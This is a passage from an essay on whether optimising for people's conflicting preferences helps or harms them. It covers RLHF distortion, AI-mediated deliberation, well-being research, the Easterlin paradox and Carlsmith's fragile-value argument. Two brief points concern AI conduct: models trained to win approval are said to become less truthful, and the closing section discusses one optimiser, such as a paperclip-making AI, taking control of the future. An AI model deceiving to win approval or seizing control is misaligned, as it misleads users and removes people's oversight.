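3. The Nash mix wins at least half the time, so 1.25N − 0.493M can't be negative. Therefore M is at most 2.53 times N.

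RLHF does worse. The table gives the worst-case distortions at b = 5 for a model that can move any distance from its starting version, and also covers the case where the model must stay close to it.

| | Free to move | Kept close to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with b |

The second row also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does not use a separate reward model. Part of that row applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a single set of scores to users' comparisons. If different people want different things from a chatbot, the top-ranked one could be much less useful on average than another on the list.

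Keeping the model close to its starting point makes RLHF's guarantee worse, even though the penalty that does this is meant to be a safeguard. Gölz and colleagues explain why using an example with only three kinds of answer.

### Toast, tripe and pizza

Suppose people ask a chatbot what to have for dinner, and it can suggest toast, tripe or pizza. Nearly everyone loves pizza, gets a little out of toast and nothing out of tripe. A tiny minority wants only tripe. They make up a fraction 10/(10 + eᵇ) of users, or about one in 2,200 when b = 10.

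| | Toast | Tripe | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the majority | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for the minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0005 | Almost 1 |
| Wins per 10,000 comparisons with pizza | 3.5 | 5.0 | |

The comparison data contain one toast answer, one tripe answer and about 88,000 pizza answers, so toast and tripe are nearly always compared with pizza and nearly always lose. Their scores depend on their few wins. The majority picks toast over pizza by mistake slightly more often than it picks tripe over pizza. But the tripe lovers choose tripe over pizza almost every time and are indifferent between toast and pizza, which is enough to give tripe a higher score than toast. If people compared toast and tripe directly, they would prefer toast 73% of the time, but that pair almost never comes up.

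Now suppose the starting model suggests toast half the time, tripe half the time and pizza almost never. The penalty lets training move the model from an even mix to a single answer, but not to a food it almost never mentions. Since tripe has a higher score than toast, the trained model suggests tripe almost every time. Average utility falls from about 0.05 to 0.0005, whereas suggesting toast instead would have raised it to 0.1.

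This result leaves more than 99.9% of users worse off, and the average is a hundred times lower than if the developers had left the model alone. It is not Pareto-worse than the starting point, because the tripe lovers gain, but it is still a very clear example of optimisation making things worse for people who disagree.

### Shortfalls and declines

Distortion compares an outcome with the best one possible, as the price of anarchy does for traffic, so most of the distortion results don't show that optimising for conflicting preferences makes outcomes worse than they were. A model whose average utility rises from 0.05 to 0.07 when 0.1 was possible has fallen short by a factor of 1.4, but its users are better off than before. In the screen-reader case, the method learns nothing from the data, so a model that started with a random mix of layouts would do about as well after training as before.

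A limit on distortion also gives some protection against decline. The developers could always keep the starting model, so the best permitted average utility is at least as high as the starting one. A method with a distortion of 2.5 therefore cannot reduce average utility below 40% of its starting level.

Training can still reduce average utility, though. Suppose that there are only two layouts, that 19% of users rely on screen readers and that the model starts by using each layout half the time. The decorative layout now wins 50.5% of comparisons. If training moves the model entirely to that layout, average utility falls from 0.136 to 0.081, and Nash learning would lead to the same result. This happens because, as in the residents' votes, the count doesn't reflect how much people care.

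In this case, the pessimist is right that harder optimisation does more damage. If developers give the penalty for moving away from the starting model a weight of 1, RLHF raises the share of decorative layouts from 50% to 50.5%, which nobody would notice. If they reduce the weight to 0.01, the share rises to 90%. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that a weak penalty can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

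### When the data match the model

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gave before training, not from RLHF itself. In the dinner example, the data are almost entirely about pizza, but the model hardly ever mentions it. If the starting model had suggested pizza 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to more than a quarter of its answers, and average utility would have risen at least fivefold.

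*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to b × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If an answer is a thousand times more common in one than in the other, B is at least 6.9. If the data and the model match, distortion grows only in proportion to b, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. According to the paper's plain-language summary, some loss is unavoidable when they don't match, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

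This greatly weakens the dinner example. Developers can also reduce the mismatch, for instance by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. But the reply doesn't solve the problem for screen-reader users. In the two-layout example, average utility falls by 40% even when the data and the starting model match perfectly.

### Different answers for different groups

The chatbot could avoid that loss by giving screen-reader users one layout and everyone else another. This would raise average utility in the first screen-reader example from 0.20, with the best single layout, to 0.28. The solution is the same as giving Maya's and Tom's bedrooms separate thermostats, and separate layouts are cheap for a company that already stores its users' settings and instructions.

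Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turned this into a training method. Developers first list the groups they want to protect. If nobody belonged to more than one group, developers could simply apply Nash learning to each group separately. But a user might be a nurse, a vegetarian and over 60, and can receive only one answer at a time. Splitting people by every combination of groups would leave too little data on each combination.

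Their method trains one model that takes account of all the groups a user belongs to. It needs only one comparison from each person, and with enough data it gives every group on the list the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. Adding more groups to the list requires only slightly more data, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many people in the sample as one that makes up 10%.

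If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group got about 93% of what the best single mix of coffees would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

The guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed. If no one lists screen-reader users, and the company has no other information that identifies them, the old limit applies to them. A company also cannot give people separate answers when they have to live with the same decision, such as which patient receives a kidney.

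### Who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions of that sort. It calculates each person's gain or loss separately, because an average can hide the people who lose. The baseline is a coin toss between the two options in each decision, so the results show whether a trained system has left someone worse off than no optimisation at all.

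Suppose a hospital's system chooses between a younger and an older patient, and separately between a sicker and a healthier one. Maya values choosing the younger patient 4 units more than choosing the older one, while Tom values it 3 units less. Both value choosing the sicker patient 2 units more than choosing the healthier one. For each kind of choice, a person's gain over the coin toss is this difference in value times the amount by which the probability of choosing the younger or sicker patient exceeds one half. Their total gain is the sum of the two. The system always chooses the sicker patient, except in the first row.

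| Rule | Chance of choosing the younger patient | Maya | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for both | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest total | 100% | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below the coin toss | 83% | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Follow Maya or Tom at random | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Maximising the total leaves Tom worse off than if nobody had trained the system. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how developers can limit the harm to any individual or group and maximise the total within that limit. The third row applies one such rule, which works like the landlord's rule against leaving a tenant below the starting point. In this example, it lowers the total by 0.17 units.

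The last row shows whether a person can gain by lying. Under the second rule, Tom could exaggerate how much he minds a choice in favour of the younger patient, reporting 5 units instead of 3. The system would then always choose the older patient, and Tom would gain 2.5 while Maya lost 1. If the system instead follows one randomly chosen person, nobody can do better by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that developers can build this lottery into a single model.

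Their results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the decision, such as age and sickness. Developers can add more features if the first list is too crude, but they still have to compare Maya's units of utility with Tom's.

### A machine that looks for common ground

Language models can also write statements that people who disagree are willing to accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. Its system, the Habermas Machine, predicts the preferences of each group member separately instead of treating the group as a single mythical user.

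*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* and a later article by many of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that the group might share. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system repeats this until it has four winners.
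3. The members rank those four, and the voting rule picks one.
4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft new ones. They vote again and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes. It uses rankings because earlier versions that added up strengths of preference gave people a reason to exaggerate.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK and covered subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. They found the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, and about as good at including the minority's. Disagreement fell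 in groups that used the machine, but not in groups without a mediator. The findings held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

The comparison with groups that had no mediator is important here because it tests optimisation against no optimisation. With a mediator, people with conflicting views ended up closer together and with a statement they could mostly endorse. More optimisation also helped, as the revised statements won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

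The commentary *Habermas Machine* notes that human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the machine did, so the machine isn't necessarily better than a person at bringing people together. Its main advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a mediator needs several minutes.

### Minorities, consensus and better arguments

Tessler and colleagues also checked whose opinions the statements reflected. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more weight than that. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which language models summarised the opinions of far larger groups. It used 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI will change life. Participants said whether they thought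 they held a minority view. In contrast to Tessler's result, every model tested represented these self-identified minority opinions less well than the rest.

The two results are compatible. The Habermas Machine predicts how each member of a small group will vote, and lets each member vote and object. A model that summarises 1,000 opinions at once does none of this. So how minorities fare seems to depend heavily on the procedure, as it did with the kidney decisions.

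Some critics think agreement is the wrong objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. This is a fair warning about using agreement as a proxy, because a group can approve of a statement for being vague or flattering. Models trained to win over simulated voters and customers often became less truthful. The experiments measured approval and agreement, so they don't show that anyone later made a better decision about childcare or immigration.

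People may also distrust such systems before they have tried them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the British results with a less encouraging study that asked 1,850 Germans how useful AI would be for various tasks in public deliberation. However, those participants were judging the idea without seeing any actual statements.

Other systems try to improve how people argue without writing a common position for them. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments, with 5,000 participants in total, in which an AI asked people to explain their views on disputed American policies. On whether to restrict gun ownership on mental health grounds, this moderated extreme positions more than writing alone or having an AI correct their grammar.

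In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested changes to people's messages during heated political conversations online. Users could accept a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and defend their views. The conversations improved even though neither person changed position on the policy.

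## Why people can get more of what they want and feel worse

The food banks that switched to an auction and the people who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements got more of what they wanted. A pessimist can still doubt that this did them much good, because people can get what they want without feeling better. In *15 theses on the optimization crisis*, the blogger notnottalmud tries to explain why so many people are dissatisfied despite their prosperity. One thesis is that companies now exploit people's momentary preferences so well that what people choose increasingly differs from what is good for them.

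### The stranger and the injection

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never finds out. If a person's life goes better whenever something they want happens, the recovery improved Parfit's life, which he finds implausible.

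People often call this the case of the stranger on a train, but the train comes from a different passage in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). There, a fellow passenger tells Parfit her ambitions, and he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that the wish won't last and that he will never see her again.

One reply is to count only desires about a person's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. The stranger's recovery then does nothing for the person who wanted it, but some events that people never learn about still affect how well their lives go. Parfit imagines an exile whose mistakes as a parent ruin his children's lives without his knowing. By the Success Theory, his own life has gone worse, because he badly wanted to be a good parent. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter rule, under which getting what you want benefits you only if you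 are aware of it.

The stranger's recovery only partly supports the pessimist's argument. A machine that cured strangers to satisfy Parfit's wishes wouldn't benefit him, but it wouldn't harm him either.

Parfit's example of an addictive drug is more troubling. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The injections give no pleasure, the desire hurts only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, and he will supply all the doses you need. Suppose each daily dose satisfies a desire of strength 10, while your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000. After a year you have satisfied 3,650 units of desire and frustrated 1,000, so if we simply add these up, the addiction has benefited you greatly. Parfit rejects this method. He thinks it more plausible to count only people's preferences about their lives as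 a whole, or about large parts of them, and you would prefer a life in which you never became addicted.

A person can want the drug without enjoying it. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) draws a related distinction between being disposed to pursue something and finding it genuinely attractive. Someone who checks a phone every few minutes may be disposed to do so without finding it attractive. An optimiser that counts every kind of satisfied desire can therefore raise its score by creating cravings and satisfying them. TikTok similarly kept students as users even though they would have paid for everyone to leave it.

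### Adaptation, standards, comparison and regret

People can also stop enjoying things they really did want. Suppose Maya moves to a flat with the balcony she has wanted for years. The table lists four reasons why she might not be any happier.

| | What happens to Maya | Could it happen if she lived alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | She gets used to the balcony and stops noticing it | Yes |
| Rising standards | She now thinks that a decent home needs a garden | Yes |
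| Comparison | Tom moves to a flat with a roof terrace | No |
| Regret | She keeps thinking about a flat by the river that she turned down | Yes |

Adaptation, rising standards and regret don't require another person, unlike comparison. A castaway who built a better hut could still get used to it, start wanting a bigger one, or wish he had built it on the other beach. These three are reasons to doubt that optimisation makes people happy, but they have little to do with conflict between people's preferences.

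Comparison can make Maya less satisfied even when she and Tom want compatible things. She may be pleased for him and still like her balcony less. But his gain reduces hers, so comparison can create a conflict much like the one over positional goods.

Other people can also strengthen the effects that would occur without them. notnottalmud argues that everyone can now see the next level up in every part of life, such as a bigger city or a $6,000 road bike, so people treat what they have gained as a means of getting the next thing instead of appreciating it.

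If Maya adapts completely to her new flat, she goes back to feeling as she did in her old one. To feel worse than that, she would have to give up something that she doesn't get used to losing. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people are less prone to adapt to changes in their family life and health, as *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) reports. Suppose a promotion adds 1 point to Maya's happiness, but working late takes away 0.5 because she sees less of her family. At first she is half a point happier. Once the pleasure of the promotion fades, she is half a point less happy than before, even though she got the job she wanted.

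### Graduates who looked for the best job

Psychologists call people who search for the best option maximisers, and people who settle for a good enough one satisficers. If regret and high standards spoil what people gain by searching, maximisers should get better results than satisficers but feel worse.

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), tested this on students about to graduate. To measure maximising, they asked 548 students at 11 colleges and universities in November 2001 to rate how well statements described them, such as that they check other radio stations even when fairly happy with the current one. The researchers surveyed the students again in February and May, as they applied for jobs and accepted offers. The table compares students in the top half for maximising with those in the bottom half. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 9.

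| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted offer | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in February | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Wishing they had pursued more options | 5.09 | 4.52 |

The maximisers' salaries were 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with their offers and reported more stress, worry and other negative feelings. The difference in satisfaction was about a third of a standard deviation, and both groups scored well above the middle of the scale, so even the maximisers were fairly happy.

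Iyengar and colleagues think this happened because of what the students paid attention to. Maximisers daydreamed more about jobs they weren't pursuing and wished more strongly that they had pursued more options. Once the researchers controlled for both, maximising no longer clearly predicted lower satisfaction. Maximisers also relied more on expert rankings, family advice and comparisons with classmates, which was associated with higher pay.

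However, nobody assigned the students to maximise or satisfice, so some other difference between them may explain the results. The maximisers already felt worse in November, when they were starting to look for jobs. The gap in negative feelings was 0.73 points then and 0.59 in May, so the search doesn't seem to have widened it, although the questions in May were slightly different. Iyengar and colleagues reply that daydreaming and wishing for more options still predicted lower satisfaction after accounting for the students' feelings in November. But students who disliked their offers for some other reason would also wish they had looked at more jobs, and the May survey asked about their satisfaction and their wishes at the same time.

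The evidence also comes from few people. Only 56% of the students answered the May survey, and the statistical models of salary and satisfaction seem to cover only about 125 of them. Salary is also only one measure of a good job. If the better-paid jobs had longer hours or duller work, the maximisers may have had good reason to be less satisfied. The students were rating offers, so their answers don't show how they felt once they started work.

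Experiments that vary the number of options provide better evidence of cause and effect. Schwartz et al. (2002) describe a series by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in which people were more likely to buy a jam when they had 6 to choose from than when they had 24. They were also more likely to buy chocolates from a choice of 6 than from 30, and those with fewer options were more satisfied with what they chose. More students wrote an extra-credit essay, and their essays were better, when they had 6 topics to choose from instead of 30, so fewer options improved the objective outcome too. But these experiments did not vary how hard people searched for the best option.

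Later work has made the picture less clear. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* reviews evidence that having many options can overwhelm people and cause regret, but can also make them feel freer and more in control. Which effect is stronger may depend on a person's goals and personality.

*Are maximizers really unhappy?* questions the scale that researchers have used to identify maximisers. One statement Iyengar and colleagues used was about having a hard time finding clothes that one really loves. People who agree may simply be hard to please. If so, the scale partly measures dissatisfaction, which would help explain why high scorers are less satisfied with their jobs.

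### The optimiser's curse

People can also feel let down by a good choice for a purely statistical reason, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose Tom is choosing between three jobs that are all worth 0 to him. He doesn't know this, so he estimates the value of each. His estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. He takes the job with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 0.85, so the job turns out, on average, about 0.85 worse than he expected, although neither of the others would have been better.

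The disappointment grows with the number of options, as figures that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* show.

| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The same thing happens when some options are better than others. Whatever the true values, a person who picks the highest of several unbiased estimates can't expect a pleasant surprise on average. The proof has three steps:

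1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, because Tom picked the highest estimate.
2. The chosen option's true value is no higher than that of the truly best option.
3. So Tom overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as he overestimates the truly best one. On average he overestimates the truly best one by zero, because his estimates are unbiased. His average disappointment is therefore zero or more.

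If the three jobs are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, Tom picks the best one 73% of the time. His average disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original simulation. These figures imply that he expects a job worth about 1.2 and gets one worth about 0.7. Choosing at random would have got him 0 on average, so comparing the jobs left him much better off, even though he feels let down.

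Disappointment therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was worse, or even that the decision was bad. The curse may help explain why people who examine many options are often disappointed. But it can't easily explain why the graduates were less satisfied, because they hadn't yet started their jobs and found out what the work was like.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew beforehand. Suppose Tom knows that the true values of jobs like these follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that his errors follow the same curve. He should then halve all his estimates. He would still choose the same job, but on average it would be as good as he expected.

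Ben-Haim objects that people may not know the probabilities this method requires. One alternative is for Tom to decide what would be acceptable and choose the job that would still meet that standard if his estimates were badly wrong. This form of satisficing is meant to protect him from his own errors rather than from regret.

### When Norwegians could look up each other's incomes

Comparison requires other people, unlike the optimiser's curse, which Tom could suffer alone. Norway provided an unusual test of comparison in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online and Norwegians could find out what their neighbours and colleagues earned. The change gave people new information about incomes without directly making anyone richer or poorer.

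Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study what happened when people could find out more about each other's incomes. The added transparency widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between relative income and happiness, because it comes from a change in what people could find out.

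The happiness gap can widen without people becoming less happy on average. Suppose richer Norwegians had rated their happiness at 8 and poorer ones at 7, and the gap then grew from 1 point to 1.29. The richer group could have gained 0.29 points, the poorer group could have lost 0.29, or the richer group could have gained 0.145 while the poorer group lost 0.145. In the last case, the average would have stayed the same if the groups were the same size. The result shows that comparisons affect happiness, but not whether they do more harm than good.

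Comparisons would lower average happiness if coming out behind hurt more than coming out ahead helped. In Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice*, Barry Schwartz reports that extreme maximisers get little pleasure from learning that they did better than others, and a good deal of dissatisfaction from learning that they did worse. If two such people compare salaries, one may gain 1 point of happiness and the other lose 3. But most people are not extreme maximisers, so we can't infer from this what happened in Norway as a whole.

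The harm also depends on how a government discloses the information. The American Economic Association reports that in 2014 Norway began letting people see who had looked up their records, which may discourage people from snooping on friends. Perez-Truglia thinks rules like this could reduce the harm while keeping the benefits of transparency.

### Whether growth makes people happier

If people compare incomes and get used to what they have, whole countries could become richer without becoming happier. Easterlin raised this possibility in 1974. In O'Connor's modern version of the Easterlin paradox, richer people and countries are happier on average than poorer ones at any given time. But over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier at a significantly faster rate. Comparison with others could explain both facts, since a pay rise moves Maya ahead of Tom only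 if he doesn't get the same rise.

It is fairly well established that people with higher incomes tend to be happier. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used data from more than 150 countries and found that doubling a person's income goes with an increase in happiness of about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. AEI's *Does money and economic growth buy happiness?* describes a study by Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask 33,000 American adults how they felt at random moments. People with higher incomes felt better, and each doubling of income went with as large an improvement above $80,000 a year as below it.

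Suppose doubling Maya's income adds 0.3 points to her happiness, and doubling everyone else's takes some away. When everyone's income doubles, including hers, she ends up happier if the loss is 0.1 points, no happier if it is 0.3, and less happy only if it is more than 0.3.

The Easterlin paradox is the claim that economic growth leaves people no happier, which critics of growth often confuse with the claim that it makes them less happy. O'Connor, who defends the paradox, says that happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries studied, but that economic growth does not explain why it rose more in some than in others.

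The table puts four estimates into the same units, the yearly gain in average happiness from one percentage point of economic growth. It assumes all four estimates use scales of about ten points. The top two rows convert Oparina and colleagues' results and give the gain we would see if growth over time had the same effect as differences in income at one time.

| Comparison | Gain in points per year |
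|---|---|
| Richer and poorer people | 0.004 |
| Richer and poorer countries | 0.006 |
| Countries over time, estimate by critics of the paradox | 0.0035 |
| Countries over time, largest estimate by its defenders | 0.01 |

The critics' figure comes from *The Demise of the Easterlin Paradox*, in which Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven analysed 118 survey series, each covering at least 20 years, from 48 countries. They found a correlation of 0.28 between economic growth and changes in happiness, so growth accounts for about 8% of the variation in those changes. The defenders' figure is the highest that Easterlin and O'Connor found in data on up to 123 countries.

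Strangely, the critics' estimate is only about a third of the defenders' largest one, so much of the dispute is about whether such a small effect is real and whether it matters. If an economy grew by 2% a year for 50 years, average happiness would rise by 0.35 points on the critics' estimate and by 1 point on the defenders' largest. The critics' estimate is also close to what differences between individuals would predict, which makes the paradox seem less puzzling. Money may have a small effect on happiness, whether one person gets it or everyone does.

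Researchers disagree more sharply about poor countries. Oparina and colleagues find that growth there makes people happier. In rich countries, they find no significant effect of income after adjusting for social factors such as health and having people to rely on. But if growth pays for better health, adjusting for health hides part of the benefit. Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether income improves these social factors or they raise income, and that the data cover only 2009 to 2019.

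O'Connor thinks studies like this can mistake a temporary recovery for a lasting gain, because happiness usually falls in a recession and rises afterwards. Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant long-run link between growth and happiness across 71 less developed countries. Nigeria's national income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. Nigeria's case shows that rapid growth is not enough to make people more satisfied, though a single country can't establish that growth caused the fall.

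Another problem is that people may reinterpret the rating scale as their circumstances change, as Prati and Senik (2026) argue in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*. Suppose Americans rated their lives at 7 in both 1960 and 1970, but in 1970 thought their lives in 1960 had deserved only a 6. The ratings from each year show no change, even though Americans in 1970 thought their lives had improved by a point.

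Prati and Senik use people's ratings of both their current and past well-being to estimate that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, in line with national income, health and education. Their estimate relies on memory, and people may like to think their lives have improved. If the estimate is right, though, rising standards changed how people rated their lives more than they changed how well those lives were going.

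None of these averages suggests that growth usually makes people less happy, but O'Connor describes one way it could. In the theory of defensive growth, people spend money to protect themselves from the damage that growth does to things they share. If factories pollute a river, for example, families who used to swim in it may build private pools. The pools raise national income, but the families may enjoy them less than they enjoyed the river. O'Connor cites recent studies in which pollution, distrust and inequality are associated with higher consumption, as the theory predicts.

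This danger depends on conditions that vary between countries. According to research O'Connor reviews, economic growth is more likely to accompany rising happiness where income inequality is stable or falling and people continue to trust one another. Easterlin concluded that governments could make people happier through full employment and a social safety net.

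## Whether people with different values could share a heavily optimised future

Full employment and a safety net appeal to people with very different values, because security and good health help with almost any goal. This agreement might not last if people could reshape the whole world. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to maximise wisdom can both support a hospital, but they would design very different civilisations.

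In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that such people couldn't share a heavily optimised future. It has three premises:

1. Value is fragile. If a powerful optimiser pursues one set of values to the limit, the result is almost worthless by any slightly different set.
2. Reflection doesn't converge. However carefully people thought about their values, those values would still differ slightly.
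3. One optimiser will control the future and pursue its values to the limit.

If value is fragile and people's values don't converge on reflection, each person's ideal future is almost worthless to everyone else. If one optimiser also takes control, nearly everyone misses out on almost all the value the future could have had for them.

The argument comes from debates about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI's dangers, warned that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. The usual example is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't make people "paperclippers" to one another. Taken to its extreme, it would imply that Maya should trust nobody but herself, and not even herself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values a little. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and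 thinks a great many people would create futures far better than paperclips. But anyone who accepts the argument about AI has to explain why it doesn't lead to the same conclusion about people.

### Whether value is fragile

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing people care about. People who never got bored might repeat a single perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care about contact with reality might spend their lives in pleasant simulations. He thinks either loss would ruin the future, but Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such a world.

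The general case for fragility concerns optimisers that can choose from far more options. Suppose Maya and Tom give identical ratings, from 0 to 10, to a thousand familiar futures. There are also a billion strange futures, and Maya and Tom each rate a few of these at 100 and the rest at 0, but her favourites are unrelated to his. An optimiser that works for Maya but can reach only the familiar futures picks one that both rate at 10. If it can reach all of them, it picks one that she rates at 100 and Tom almost certainly rates at 0. The extra power makes Tom much worse off, even though he and Maya agree about every familiar future.

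The example assumes that their agreement disappears completely among the strange futures. If it only weakened, as with strong arms and strong grips, Tom would still do well. Carlsmith says defenders of fragility need to explain much better when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that although a face without a nose looks badly wrong, programs trained to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Small errors in copying people's values might be equally mild.

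Optimising for the wrong balance of values does much less damage than leaving one out entirely. Suppose Maya and Tom both want a future with happiness and achievement, and would think it worthless if either were missing. Let h and a be the shares of resources that go to each. Maya rates a future at h⁰·⁷ × a⁰·³ and Tom rates it at h⁰·³ × a⁰·⁷. Maya's ideal is to devote 70% of resources to happiness and 30% to achievement, and Tom finds this 71% as good as his own ideal. But an optimiser that maximised only happiness would devote nothing to achievement, and both would rate the result at zero.

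Some values are also easy to satisfy. A person who wants only that nobody suffers would not object to a universe of paperclips. So fragility does not hold for all slightly different values, though it may hold for many.

Even where it holds, "almost worthless" means worth little compared with the best possible future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But a reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that the others need not be barren. Our own world, even without any of its harms, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. A future could fall just as far short of Maya's ideal and still be better for her than the present.

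### Whether reflection brings people together

Much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence would settle disputes like this, and very capable AI advisers could point out mistakes in people's reasoning.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. People agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for many purposes, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both and must decide how to use them. People also conform to avoid trouble. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

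Forethought also compares moral reflection to a walk. If two people set off from the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, people today may agree only because they haven't taken their moral reflection very far.

Even if there are objective moral truths, people might not end up with the same values. They could discover these truths and not care, or could avoid learning them, much as some people avoid being told how much they should give to charity. If there are no such truths, it is even less clear why people with different starting points would end up agreeing. People who all wanted to fill the universe with pleasure would still have to agree on which experience was best. Carlsmith imagines them splitting into rival camps, each favouring a slightly different kind of bliss.

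These are good reasons to doubt that people would agree exactly, but exact agreement matters only if value is fragile. In the example of happiness and achievement, Maya and Tom never converge, yet Tom loses at most 29% of his ideal.

Forethought also concludes that if the best future is a very narrow target, either hardly anyone would converge on it or many different kinds of being would. This counts against the common hope that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. A shared human nature seems too vague to lead everyone to such a narrow target. That would take something more powerful, such as arguments that persuade any intelligent being.

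### An equal share for everyone

The premise that one optimiser will control everything may be the easiest to reject. As Carlsmith points out, people have never shared a single set of values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and elections stop anyone from imposing their own. A commenter on his essay adds that if people with different values were always a threat, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. But few of us would expect to live better on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion, even though each of us would have ten times as much of the power.

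One of Goetz's readers suggested that people with different values could share the future by dividing the universe into equal parts, running each part according to one person's preferences, and allowing trade between the parts. The reader presented this as a lower bound on how well people could do, and one far better than the present.

The arithmetic supports this if there is enough to divide. If total resources grow a millionfold and the population stays the same, an equal share would be a million times today's average. Even someone who now has 10,000 times the average would have 100 times what they have now. Voluntary trade between the parts could only increase these gains.

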